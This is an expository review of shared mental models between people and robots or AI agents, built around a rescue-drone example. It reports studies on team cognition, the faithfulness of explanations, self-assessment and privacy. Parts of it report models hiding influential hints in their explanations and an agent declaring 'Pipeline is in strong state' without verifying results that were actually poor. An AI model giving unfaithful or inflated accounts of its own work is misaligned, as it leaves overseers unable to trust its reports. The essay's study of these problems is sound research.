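| Situation | Operator's choice for the drone | Drone's policy | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It detects a warm shape | Hover | Hover | Hover |
| Rain weakens its camera | Fly lower | Fly lower | Fly lower |
| It loses the radio link | Return to base | Return to base | Climb to regain the link |
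| Its battery falls to 30% | Keep searching | Return to base | Return to base |

The operator and the drone agree in three cases out of four, so their similarity is 0.75. The drone agrees with the expert in three cases, for an accuracy of 0.75, and the operator in two, for an accuracy of 0.5. When the radio link fails, the operator and the drone agree but are both wrong.

The similarity score could rise to 1 in two ways. If the drone explained its battery limit and the operator accepted it, the operator's accuracy would rise to 0.75. If the drone instead adopted the operator's preference, the drone's accuracy would fall to 0.5, and it might run out of power over the river.

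The score also measures what the operator wants the drone to do, which may differ from what they expect it to do. An operator who knew about the battery limit but disliked it would score 0.75 on preference and 1 on prediction. The prediction score would better indicate whether the drone will surprise them.

Some agreement may also be due to chance. If the drone had only two possible actions in each situation, an operator who chose at random would score 0.5 on average.

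### What other measures capture and miss

Researchers who study human teams often ask people how concepts are related. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical version, in which participants rate pairs of concepts from −4 (a lot of one requires little of the other) to 4 (a lot of one requires a lot of the other). For drone operators, one pair might be "altitude" and "image detail". Ten concepts make 45 pairs. A program such as Pathfinder can turn each person's ratings into a network of related concepts, and researchers then measure how much the networks overlap.

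These ratings capture how people organise their knowledge. Two operators may both know that it is raining and that the drone has descended, but only one may connect the two facts.

This organisation seems to affect how well people work together. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, combined 23 studies of 1,511 teams to see whether the choice of measure changed the results. When researchers used relatedness ratings, the similarity of teammates' mental models had a correlation of 0.27 with teamwork, such as planning and coordination (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). The correlation was 0.31 for studies using Pathfinder networks, though there were only three of these, and −0.05, close to zero, for those using questionnaires and rating scales. However, similarity was related to the team's performance whichever method the researchers used.

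Relatedness ratings are hard to apply to software. A programmer could read the drone's code to work out how rain affects its altitude, but the ratings would describe the programmer's understanding. A language model could give the ratings itself, but they might bear little relation to how it acts during a rescue.

Self-report scales ask people whether their team has a shared understanding. Van Rensburg and colleagues developed one with 20 items about equipment, task execution, interaction, team members and timing. People can complete such a scale in a few minutes, and it suits any kind of team, whereas relatedness ratings require a detailed analysis of each task. But a scale measures only what people believe about their team, so, as van Rensburg and colleagues acknowledge, it can indicate a shared understanding where there is none.

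That belief may still matter. An operator who doesn't realise that the drone already has the right plan may waste time checking it. In a study they cite, teams whose members perceived a shared understanding had greater viability, meaning roughly that they were better able to keep working together. Teams whose members actually had similar models performed better.

Experiments on displays more often use situation-awareness probes, such as the questions that Verhagen and colleagues asked when they paused each rescue. These probes test whether the person knows that the robot is searching the farmhouse, but not whether the person knows how it will behave in the next building. They also don't measure the robot's model of the person.

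Predictions of a partner's next move are closer to what a team needs, and researchers can test them in both directions. They can ask the operator where the drone will go next, and compare the drone's forecast of the operator's next action with what the operator does. Both results need a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common move. If a drone flies straight on at nine decisions out of ten, an operator who always answers "straight on" will be right 90% of the time without knowing what makes it turn.

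Nikolaidis and Shah also measured how uncertain their robot was about a person's next action. They used the entropy rate, which in slightly simplified notation is:

*H = −Σ μ(s) Σ T(s, s′) log T(s, s′)*

Here, *T(s, s′)* is the probability, in the robot's model, that the person's next action will lead from situation *s* to situation *s′*. The inner sum measures the uncertainty about what happens next, and *μ(s)* weights each situation by how often it occurs in the long run. With logarithms to base 2, a situation with two equally likely next moves has 1 bit of uncertainty. If one of the two moves has a probability of 90%, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits.

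A falling entropy rate means the robot's model makes more definite predictions about the person. Even nearly certain predictions could be wrong if the person suddenly changes their method.

Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Is a Process*, doubt that any single test can establish understanding, because a system can pass a test without having the knowledge the test was meant to detect. An image classifier may label a picture correctly, then change its answer when someone adds a tiny amount of noise. They recommend a series of probes to explore where understanding fails. Such probes might show that an operator can predict that the drone will hover over a warm shape in dry weather, but doesn't know what it will do in rain.

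Blaha and colleagues argue that these probes must use natural language. This seems too strict for a drone, because its operator could also learn a lot by changing the weather in a simulator and watching what the drone does.

### What happens in human teams?

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a computer combat simulation. Each student rated how concepts were related, and a network program compared the two partners' ratings. The researchers measured mental models of the task separately from those of the team. For both kinds, pairs with more similar models went on to work together better and perform better. In the analysis, better teamwork accounted for the whole relationship between model similarity and performance.

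A much larger body of evidence points the same way. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of team cognition, which covers what team members know and how that knowledge is distributed among them. Across 3,512 teams, team cognition correlated with performance at 0.38. The table gives the results for different kinds of team cognition. "Objective performance" includes only measures such as simulation scores, not ratings by supervisors or team members.

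| Kind of team cognition | Correlation with performance | Correlation with objective performance |
|---|---|---|
| Members' models are similar | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Members' models are accurate | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Members know different things and know who knows what | 0.44 | 0.42 |

A correlation of 0.30 is useful but not strong. If similarity and performance both follow a bell curve, a team with above-average similarity has about a 60% chance of performing above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation also varied a lot between studies. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that the true correlation in most settings lies between 0.05 and 0.54.

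Similarity and accuracy predicted performance about equally well, since the difference between 0.30 and 0.34 is within the margin of error. The combined evidence doesn't support a general rule that teams with similar models do better than teams with more accurate but less similar ones, a claim for which Nikolaidis and Shah cite a study by Marks and colleagues (2002). Similarity may partly reflect accuracy, because two well-trained people are likely to agree on the right answer.

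The highest correlations were for teams whose members had different knowledge and knew who knew what. The difference was at least as large for objective performance, so it was not just a result of generous ratings by supervisors. This is encouraging for teams of people and machines, which could hardly have identical knowledge. For example, if a drone's operator can hear the radio but the drone can't, the operator needs to know this and the drone needs some way to represent it.

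Having similar or accurate mental models correlated more strongly with performance in teams whose members depended on each other moderately (0.38) than in teams whose members depended on each other heavily (0.28). The correlation with teamwork, however, was stronger in the heavily dependent teams (0.34 against 0.21). A designer therefore can't assume that matching mental models will help more when a drone and its operator work more closely together.

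These are correlations, so similar models may not cause the better performance. Teams that do well may find it easier to agree, and members with more experience may have both similar models and greater skill. The results also come from human teams, so they don't show how strong the relationship would be if one member were software.

### Training a person and a robot by swapping jobs

Nikolaidis and Shah tried to match the mental models of a person and a robot through cross-training, a practice from human teams in which members learn about each other's roles by taking them on. They recruited 36 people at MIT to work with an industrial robot called Abbie. Each person placed screws in three positions, and Abbie drilled them.

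Some participants preferred to place every screw before the drilling began, while others wanted Abbie to drill each screw as soon as it was in place. Participants described their preferred method before training, and the researchers deliberately started Abbie with a different one.

The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups, who both trained in a virtual environment. The cross-training group repeated this cycle:

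1. The person placed the screws and the robot drilled them. The software recorded the person's actions and updated its estimate of what they would do in each situation.
2. The two swapped jobs. The software treated each drilling action the person chose as one that the robot should prefer in that situation. Meanwhile, the robot placed screws by drawing from its estimate of how the person would place them.
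3. The software calculated a new policy for the robot from both sets of observations.

In the comparison group, the person always placed the screws and marked each drilling action as good, neutral or bad. The robot learned from these marks through reinforcement learning, in which software comes to favour actions that earn rewards.

Afterwards, everyone did the task with the physical robot.

| Measure | Swapped jobs | Marked the robot's actions | p |
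|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score (0 to 1) | 0.96 | 0.75 | < 0.01 |
| "Abbie perceives accurately what my preferences are" (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 2.76 | < 0.01 |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 | < 0.01 |
| Time when person and robot both moved | 5.44 seconds | 3.18 seconds | 0.02 |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 seconds | 10.17 seconds | 0.04 |
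| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.61 seconds | 9.22 seconds | 0.04 |

The times cover only the 20 participants who wanted to place one screw while Abbie drilled another, because people with other methods would have waited for different lengths of time. The paper reports a 41% drop in the person's waiting time, but the averages give a drop of 29%. The 41% is how much longer the comparison group waited.

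For the 28 participants who kept the same preference throughout, the robot also became less uncertain about their next actions when they had swapped jobs (p = 0.04).

Unlike most experiments on displays, this one compared the person's model with the robot's and also measured the robot's uncertainty about the person. The models came to match. But most participants kept their original preference, and Abbie started with a different policy, so the robot must have done most of the adapting. The experiment is better evidence that the robot learned what people wanted than that people learned how the robot worked.

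The two groups also taught the robot in very different ways. A person who drills a screw shows the robot exactly what to do, whereas a bad mark shows only that one action was wrong. Cross-training may have produced a closer match because demonstrations are more informative, whether or not swapping jobs gave people any insight into the robot. Researchers could separate these effects by having another group demonstrate the drilling without seeing the robot place screws.

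The task was also very simple, with only three screws, so the similarity score depended on only a few choices. No preferred order was more dangerous than another, so the robot could adopt the person's preference without harm. A drone that adopted its operator's preference for ignoring a low battery would also improve its similarity score, even though that preference is dangerous.

The closer match probably helped the team work more smoothly. Nikolaidis and Shah observed that some people waited because they were unsure what Abbie would do, and others waited because Abbie had not learned their method. In both cases, the person's and the robot's models did not match. But the researchers also suggest that cross-training may have increased people's trust in the robot, making them more willing to move while it was moving. Some people in the comparison group stood back from it. The study did not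 test which explanation accounted for more of the difference, or whether teams finished the task faster.

The difference in trust seems appropriate, because people put less trust in the robot that had learned their preferences less well. However, cross-training sessions lasted slightly longer, and the researchers could not measure training times reliably because participants often interrupted the sessions to talk to them. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from extra time with the robot.

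### Did transparency produce the match?

Abbie gave neither group an explanation, so the experiment didn't test transparency in the usual sense. But one part of cross-training comes close to robot-of-human transparency. When Abbie placed the screws, it did what its model predicted the person would do. Someone who always worked from left to right, but saw Abbie start on the right, could tell that its model of them was wrong. The experiment didn't test whether people noticed this.

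Experiments that did vary transparency mostly measured only the person's side.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Measure of the person's model | Measure of the machine's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaidis and Shah | How the person trained the robot | Choices for the robot's actions | The robot's policy and its uncertainty about the person |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Information on the robot's display | Questions about the robot's actions, reasons and future | None |
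| Verhagen and colleagues | Messages from the robot | Questions about the robot's actions and findings | None |
| Lakhmani | Icons about the person, and questions from the robot | Questions about the situation | None, as the robot followed a script |

The experiments with displays and messages show that transparency can give people a more accurate picture of a robot. For example, people who worked separately from Verhagen and colleagues' robot knew more about what it was doing when it explained its actions than when it stayed silent. Since only the robot's messages differed, they probably caused the improvement. But the questions tested knowledge of one moment, which people can have without being able to predict what the robot will do in new situations. The improvement also had no clear effect on the team's performance.

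A better experiment would combine the two approaches. One group would practise the robot's job, one would receive explanations, one would do both and one would do neither. The researchers would ask everyone to predict the robot's actions, and would compare the robot's predictions of each person with what that person did. Halfway through, they could change something important, such as the battery limit, and count how many errors each side made before its predictions recovered. This would test synchronisation as well as the initial match. It would also show whether explanations work faster than practice, which seems likely for a rare event such as a lost radio link.

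Practice prepares a machine only for the kind of partner it has practised with. Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*, describe OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that beat human champions at the video game Dota 2. The networks coordinated well with each other but performed worse when some teammates were people. Stowers and colleagues report that later researchers attributed this to the networks having trained only with one another. A fleet of drones could likewise share an excellent model of the search and still be very hard for an operator to work with.

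Stowers and colleagues recommend that machines build models of their human teammates from observation, including what those people know, want and are likely to do next. Zhang and colleagues' agent, which ran on a language model, made such inferences about its partner. Agents like this one are harder to score than Abbie, because they may have no fixed policy that researchers can read and compare with a person's choices. Researchers would have to put the agent in each situation several times and record what it did. They would also have to repeat the test after a long conversation or a software update, since either might change the agent's behaviour.

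### Is interaction more important than shared knowledge?

Nancy Cooke, a researcher on team cognition, argues that interaction between team members matters more than the knowledge they share. On this view, researchers would learn less from testing each partner's mental model than from watching, for example, how quickly news of a closed bridge reaches the partner planning the route and what that partner then does.

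This approach suits human-machine teams because it doesn't require comparing a mind with a computer program. Observers can see delays, repeated questions and missed handovers directly. The waiting times in Nikolaidis and Shah's experiment are one such measure, and they would mean the same thing whatever software controlled the robot.

Some evidence from human teams fits Cooke's view. In Mathieu and colleagues' simulation, similar mental models were linked to performance only through better teamwork. Lyons and colleagues report that successful teams ask fewer questions but still get all the information they need, and that teams usually perform better when members volunteer information.

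However, a person can volunteer useful information only if they have some idea of what their partner needs. An operator who tells the drone about a closed bridge before it requests the information must know, or guess, that its route crosses the bridge and that its map is out of date. Good interaction depends partly on a good model of the partner, so a defender of shared mental models can reasonably claim that Cooke's measures detect the results of that model.

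DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's larger meta-analysis supports this reply. Teamwork and cohesion (how strongly members are drawn to the team and its work) together explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. If knowledge were only a by-product of interaction, adding it should not have explained so much more of the variation.

The comparison is not quite fair to Cooke, though, because the researchers' list of terms for team cognition includes "task coordination" and "expertise coordination", which she could reasonably count as interaction. The researchers also had to take some correlations from other meta-analyses, which covered different teams.

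The two views are easier to reconcile when interaction is considered over time. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus quote Kozlowski and Ilgen (2006), who say in a review that repeated interaction creates shared structures, which guide later interaction. An operator might at first ask the drone why it has stopped. After a few answers, they can recognise without asking that it has stopped to check for life signs, and later exchanges become shorter.

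Lim and Klein (2006) describe the theory that people with similar mental models can anticipate each other when time is short and they can't talk much, so shared knowledge should matter most then. If the drone loses its radio link over the valley, its operator can no longer check where it is going. An operator who knows that it will return to base can send the second drone to finish the search, but one who expects it to climb and reconnect may wait for a signal instead.

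## Can a machine report accurately on itself and on its partner?

When a drone reports that it will return to base, an operator may rely on that report and send out a second drone. Lyons's model and the bidirectional models all assume that such reports are true. How safe this assumption is depends on how the machine produces the report and whether the report is about the machine or the person.

A report can be wrong about the world, as when the drone's map is out of date, or about the machine itself, as when the drone gives a reason that played no part in its decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, because a fluent, persuasive explanation can leave out what influenced the answer.

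### Reading the reason from the rules

Some robots can report their actual reasons because of the way their software works. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, describe a system called DIARC, which stores facts and rules in explicit form and uses them both to decide and to explain. In one demonstration, a person asks a robot for a mug. The robot's reasoning runs as follows:

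1. The mug belongs to Ravenna.
2. Ravenna has not given the robot permission to use it.
3. Using someone's property without permission is improper.
4. The robot may hand over an object only if using it is proper, so it must refuse.

The robot refuses "because it belongs to Ravenna, and I need Ravenna's permission". The reasons it gives are the conditions of the rule that blocked the action, so the software doesn't have to generate a separate explanation. Scheutz and colleagues argue that deep neural networks have no such access to their own workings. A network's explanation may be a rationalisation after the event, and it might not describe what caused the behaviour.

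DIARC checks whether the speaker has the authority to give an instruction, whether the robot can carry it out, whether the robot has an obligation or permission to do so, and whether doing so would break a norm. When the robot refuses, it reports which check failed. For instance, a robot holding a knife in the air refuses to let go because that would be unsafe.

A robot can give a reason that matches its stored knowledge and still mislead people. In another demonstration, a person teaches a robot to squat by listing the steps, one of which is to crouch. The robot then reports that it can't squat because it doesn't know how to crouch. That is accurate, since its stored knowledge has no entry for crouching. But the robot has no legs, so a person who believed the report might waste time trying to teach it to crouch. If its programmers had recorded that it cannot crouch, the robot would have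 given that more useful answer.

Explicit rules also depend on what the sensors supply. A drone's planner may correctly report that it is hovering because the drone's detector identified a person, but the detector is a neural network that cannot report why it classified a warm rock as a person. Barnes and colleagues describe this as a paradox of machine learning, because more sophisticated methods tend to be more opaque. People may then distrust the system because they can't see how it works, or trust it too much because it usually works. One remedy Barnes and colleagues discuss is adding a layer of software to interpret the network's results, but this layer would produce an account after the event, which is what Scheutz and colleagues warn about.

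The DIARC dialogues are demonstrations rather than an experiment, and Scheutz and colleagues call their current methods very limited. A robot that had to foresee every consequence of an instruction would need far more rules than anyone has written.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

A language model can explain many more kinds of decision than hand-written rules can, but it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. Researchers can test the explanation by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

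Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The study used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the least faithful model acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and the most faithful 89.9%. An earlier study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

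An operator might see a model's final answer but not the reasoning before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

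On these figures, someone who read only the answers would miss the influence about two-thirds of the time. The true gap between reasoning and answer may be smaller, because the study counted keywords such as "professor", "source" and "pattern". An ordinary word like "source" could appear by chance in reasoning that typically runs to thousands of words or word fragments. Keyword counts also miss paraphrases. Results in this field generally depend on the method used. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

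Planted hints show whether a model hides an influence, but an operator has a more practical use for an explanation, which is to predict what the machine will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test this directly. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer then predicts how the model will answer a similar question, for example about an older patient. The observer makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

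*(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)*

If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation adds 9 of a possible 30 points and scores 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

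However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would avoid taking active measures on principle. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, although an observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight.

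The observers in this study were themselves language models, and every question had only two possible answers, so the scores don't show how much a drone's operator would gain from such explanations. But the results do show that the explanations can be useful and that it isn't safe to trust them without checking.

It is unclear whether larger models will solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations also improved with size in two open-weight model families, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, but found no clear trend among proprietary models. A single test may also mislead, because removing a comma from the input can change a model's output (*From Plausible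 to Actionable*, 2026).

Unfaithful explanations are dangerous partly because explanations can lead people to trust a robot. Barnes and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues (2016) in which people trusted robots that were not always reliable, provided the robots could explain their suggestions. Barnes and colleagues count this in favour of explaining. However, the same trust would be misplaced if the explanation were plausible but unfaithful.

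### How well can an agent judge its own work?

A drone that warns that its sensors are weak in the mountains is assessing its own proficiency. A machine can do this before, during and after a task, then compare its estimates with the results and correct later ones. Scheutz and colleagues have begun to develop algorithms for this. They suggest that a robot could simulate a task it has been given, warn of likely failures, and state its assumptions. If the person wants the robot to act before it has finished checking, it should also report that the check is incomplete.

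Language models can estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task, but the estimates are not very good. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success beforehand, at three points during the work, and afterwards. In another version, the researchers told the copy to look for bugs in the finished work before estimating.

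The last three columns of the table show how well the estimates distinguished successes from failures. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average estimate afterwards | Before | Afterwards | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
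| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident and had little ability to tell which tasks had gone wrong. Seeing the finished work didn't seem to help. Each model's estimates from before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than its estimates from afterward, although the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reasonable-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, a model raised its estimated chance of success from 45% to 82% after seeing a plausible solution that then failed.

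Claude's estimates during the work had a different fault. On average they fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but they fell more on tasks that succeeded (by 46 points) than on tasks that failed (by 38). If a drone's estimates behaved this way, the message "I am less sure than I was" would not indicate that the search was going badly.

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for successes and failures by nearly the same amount, and the researchers got much better calibration by rescaling the original estimates to fit the results. But rescaling can't separate good work from bad. Suppose a drone searches fields properly 35% of the time and reports a 35% chance of success after every search. Its reports are perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use them to decide which field to search again.

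Events that a model rates as more likely can even happen less often. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), events to which models gave a probability of 55–65% happened 35.3% of the time, while those given 35–45% happened 66.7% of the time. A standard measure of calibration error also rose from 0.079 to 0.211 when the researchers sorted the same forecasts into ten groups instead of five. A manufacturer's claim that its drone is "well calibrated" therefore means little unless the manufacturer also explains how it measured calibration.

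These results come mostly from programming and question answering. Newer models may be better calibrated, but there is little evidence on them. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which tests ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open mathematical conjectures, observes that nobody has adequately studied how well such models judge their own chances of success on research-level mathematics.

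Designers can rely less on a machine's self-assessment by having it report evidence instead of a verdict. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to improve a learning program. The agent reported "Pipeline is in strong state" when the program's average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the version it was supposed to beat. It had changed some code or started a job but had not checked the result. If it had been required to show both scores, anyone could have seen the problem. Similarly, a drone that reports "I covered the field twice with a working camera" instead of "The search went well" gives its operator something to check.

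### Estimating a person's state

Reports about the person pose a further difficulty because the machine has to infer workload, fatigue and emotion from signals such as heart rate, blinking, tone of voice or missed alerts. Rauffet combined physiological and behavioural data to classify people's mental workload during a simulated surveillance task, and also studied assistance that the system triggers when it detects a high workload.

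Each of these signals has other possible causes. An operator's pulse may rise because they are stressed, have just run upstairs or have found a survivor. They may blink slowly because they are tired or because there is smoke in the room, and raise their voice because they are angry or because a helicopter is landing outside. In a laboratory, researchers can keep most of these causes constant, and they have an independent indication of the workload because they set the difficulty of the task. At a rescue, the causes are mixed together and nobody records the operator's true state, so it is hard to count the detector's mistakes. A high score in a simulator is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in the field.

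Measures of workload can disagree even in the laboratory, as blinks and self-reports did in Wright and colleagues' experiment with a robot that replied to people. A designer who had built a detector from blinks alone would have reached a different conclusion about which robot was harder to work with than one who had used only self-reports.

People also adjust how they work when demand rises, which Rauffet studies as cognitive control. For example, an overloaded operator might keep answering the drone promptly by checking only the clearest images. A detector based on response times would register nothing unusual, even though the operator was missing the faint images.

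Monitoring what people say to each other may be more practical. Rauffet developed a method for tracking common ground, or mutual understanding, in a team's conversation. He applied it to the dialogue between two fighter pilots, as a step towards a system that would coach teams. A suspected misunderstanding is easier to check than suspected stress, because the system could ask, "Do you both mean the north bridge?"

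### When a wrong estimate moves control

An incorrect estimate of the operator's state can do much more harm if it triggers a transfer of control than if it only puts up a message that wastes a few seconds. Suppose an operator sees what may be a hand under some rubble. Their pulse rises and they stop answering alerts while they study the picture. The drone estimates that they are overloaded, takes control and flies on to the next area. The operator, alarmed at losing the picture, grabs the controls. Their pulse rises again, and the drone treats this as further evidence of overload, even though its own takeover caused the rise.

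Banning automatic handovers would not remove the danger, because a drone could fail to detect that its operator had fallen asleep and keep waiting for approval while its battery ran down. When there is time, it is better for the drone to announce its estimate of the operator's state and wait briefly before acting on it. An operator who is awake can reply, "I am looking at a casualty. Stay here." If no reply comes, the silence is further evidence that the operator is asleep.

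The harm from a wrong handover also depends on what the machine does after it takes control. If the drone hovers in place, the operator can recover in seconds, but if it flies away, they may not find the same patch of rubble again. A car about to crash has no time for either precaution, but a drone on a search can usually hover safely for ten seconds.

### Do language models ask for what they lack?

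Barnes and colleagues wrote in 2019 that people and agents could not communicate as human teams do until language processing improved. One compromise at the time was Controlled English, a restricted language with a specialised vocabulary for a single field, such as military intelligence. In a laboratory, an agent using it could help a person analyse intelligence, but Barnes and colleagues expected such systems to cope poorly with anything new. With a language model, an operator can write almost anything, so it matters more that the machine asks when the operator has left something out.

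Models detect some of the gaps in their own knowledge. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four models could answer a question directly or search for missing information first. They chose to search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right.

But a model that notices missing information doesn't always ask for it. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gave reasoning models problems that lacked necessary information. Most of the models noted early on that a problem might be unsolvable, but they usually kept working on it instead of declining to answer. An operator might ask a drone to "search the field by the school" in a town with two schools. A model with this habit could note the ambiguity, weigh up both schools at length, and then fly to one without asking.

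More capable models are not necessarily more careful. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, two models gave a definite answer to every unanswerable question when the researchers supplied the most evidence, although a smaller model from one of the same developers never did. Since a model may detect that information is missing without acting on it, a designer could add a separate rule, such as having the drone's flight software block takeoff until the instruction identifies exactly one place on the map.

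Getting a model to monitor its own uncertainty can also lower its success rate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three methods of doing this on five models and five sets of tasks. Average success was 28.6% with the simplest method and 27.0% with the one designed to prompt useful questions. The difference is small, and preventing one serious mistake by asking a question might justify it. But GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on every set of tasks with every method, so an agent that asks only when its confidence is low would probably ask too rarely.

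Understanding what a person wants is harder than detecting a missing fact. Zhang and colleagues' agent inferred its partner's state during live work, but most tests of this ability use questions with fixed answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same series on three such tests. The reasoning models did better on one test, but worse on the second in every pairing and on the third in most pairings. Extra reasoning therefore does not reliably improve a model's grasp of what people believe or intend. The tests also do not cover an operator whose priorities change during a shift, perhaps from finding casualties to guiding an ambulance.

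The machine must also decide whether to accept what the person tells it. In one of Scheutz and colleagues' demonstrations, a robot refuses to walk backwards because it has no rear sensors. The person says the area behind it is safe, and the robot answers that it cannot know this because it does not trust the person. The answer accurately reflects the robot's rules, which let it accept a fact it can't verify only from someone on its list of trusted people. But it is misleading as a report on the person, because it sounds like a judgement of character when the person is just not on the list.

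Scheutz and colleagues suggest that the robot could explain that it accepts such facts only from specific people, which would be more polite and more informative. But they warn that revealing whom it trusts could help an intruder impersonate one of those people. A drone at a disaster site might reasonably give its full reasons to the rescue team and only a short refusal to a stranger.

### A display of stress is also a record of it

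When a drone displays "You may be overloaded", its software has produced information about the operator's mental state. If the software stores the message, a manager could later use it to decide who gets promoted. So the operator may have good reason to object to such a report, even when it helps the team.

*Robots and Transparency* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) sets out what European data protection law requires when robots process personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever controls the data must tell people, concisely and in plain language, who is processing it, what it includes, why it is needed and how long it will be kept. People also have a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. A system that suspended operators whenever it detected stress, with no human involved, could easily conflict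 with that right.

Felzmann and colleagues list several conditions for informed consent, among them that the person understands the likely effects, agrees actively and is free from coercion. They consider a tick box under a long list of terms ethically insufficient. Freedom from coercion is especially hard to ensure at work, because an operator who expects to lose their job for refusing the sensor isn't free to refuse. Consent is also difficult with robots because people tend to treat them as living beings and may not realise that the robots collect data at all.

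Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act goes beyond consent by prohibiting AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's introductory recitals treat fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, and give the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Lyons's human state model includes both emotions and physical states. A civilian rescue service could have a drone report that its operator seemed tired, but a report that the operator seemed angry would need a justification under the safety exception. Mental workload is not clearly either one. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover many of the machines that Lyons and Chen's group had in mind.

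The safety argument for monitoring operators is that their mistakes could harm other people. A casualty in the valley has no say in whether a tired operator keeps working, and the operator may be the last to realise how tired they are. On the other side, HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, which draws on a research review and focus groups, reports that people should be fully informed about what a robot can do and what data it shares. It adds that too much openness can make a robot less effective where people confide in it, as in therapy.

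Privacy can also improve safety. Operators who fear that a record of stress will harm their careers may hide their symptoms or stop telling the drone when they are overloaded. The team then loses its most direct source of information about them. A service could reduce this fear by showing the estimate to the operator alone and telling the supervisor only that somebody needs a break.

Deleting every estimate at the end of the shift would protect operators further but would also destroy evidence. If a drone took control at the wrong moment and a casualty died, investigators would need to find out what the drone had inferred about the operator and why. Felzmann and colleagues note that transparency includes the ability to trace data processing step by step afterwards, for example in an audit. One compromise is to lock the records, open them only after an accident, and delete them after a fixed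 period. Operators would need to know these rules before they put on the sensor.
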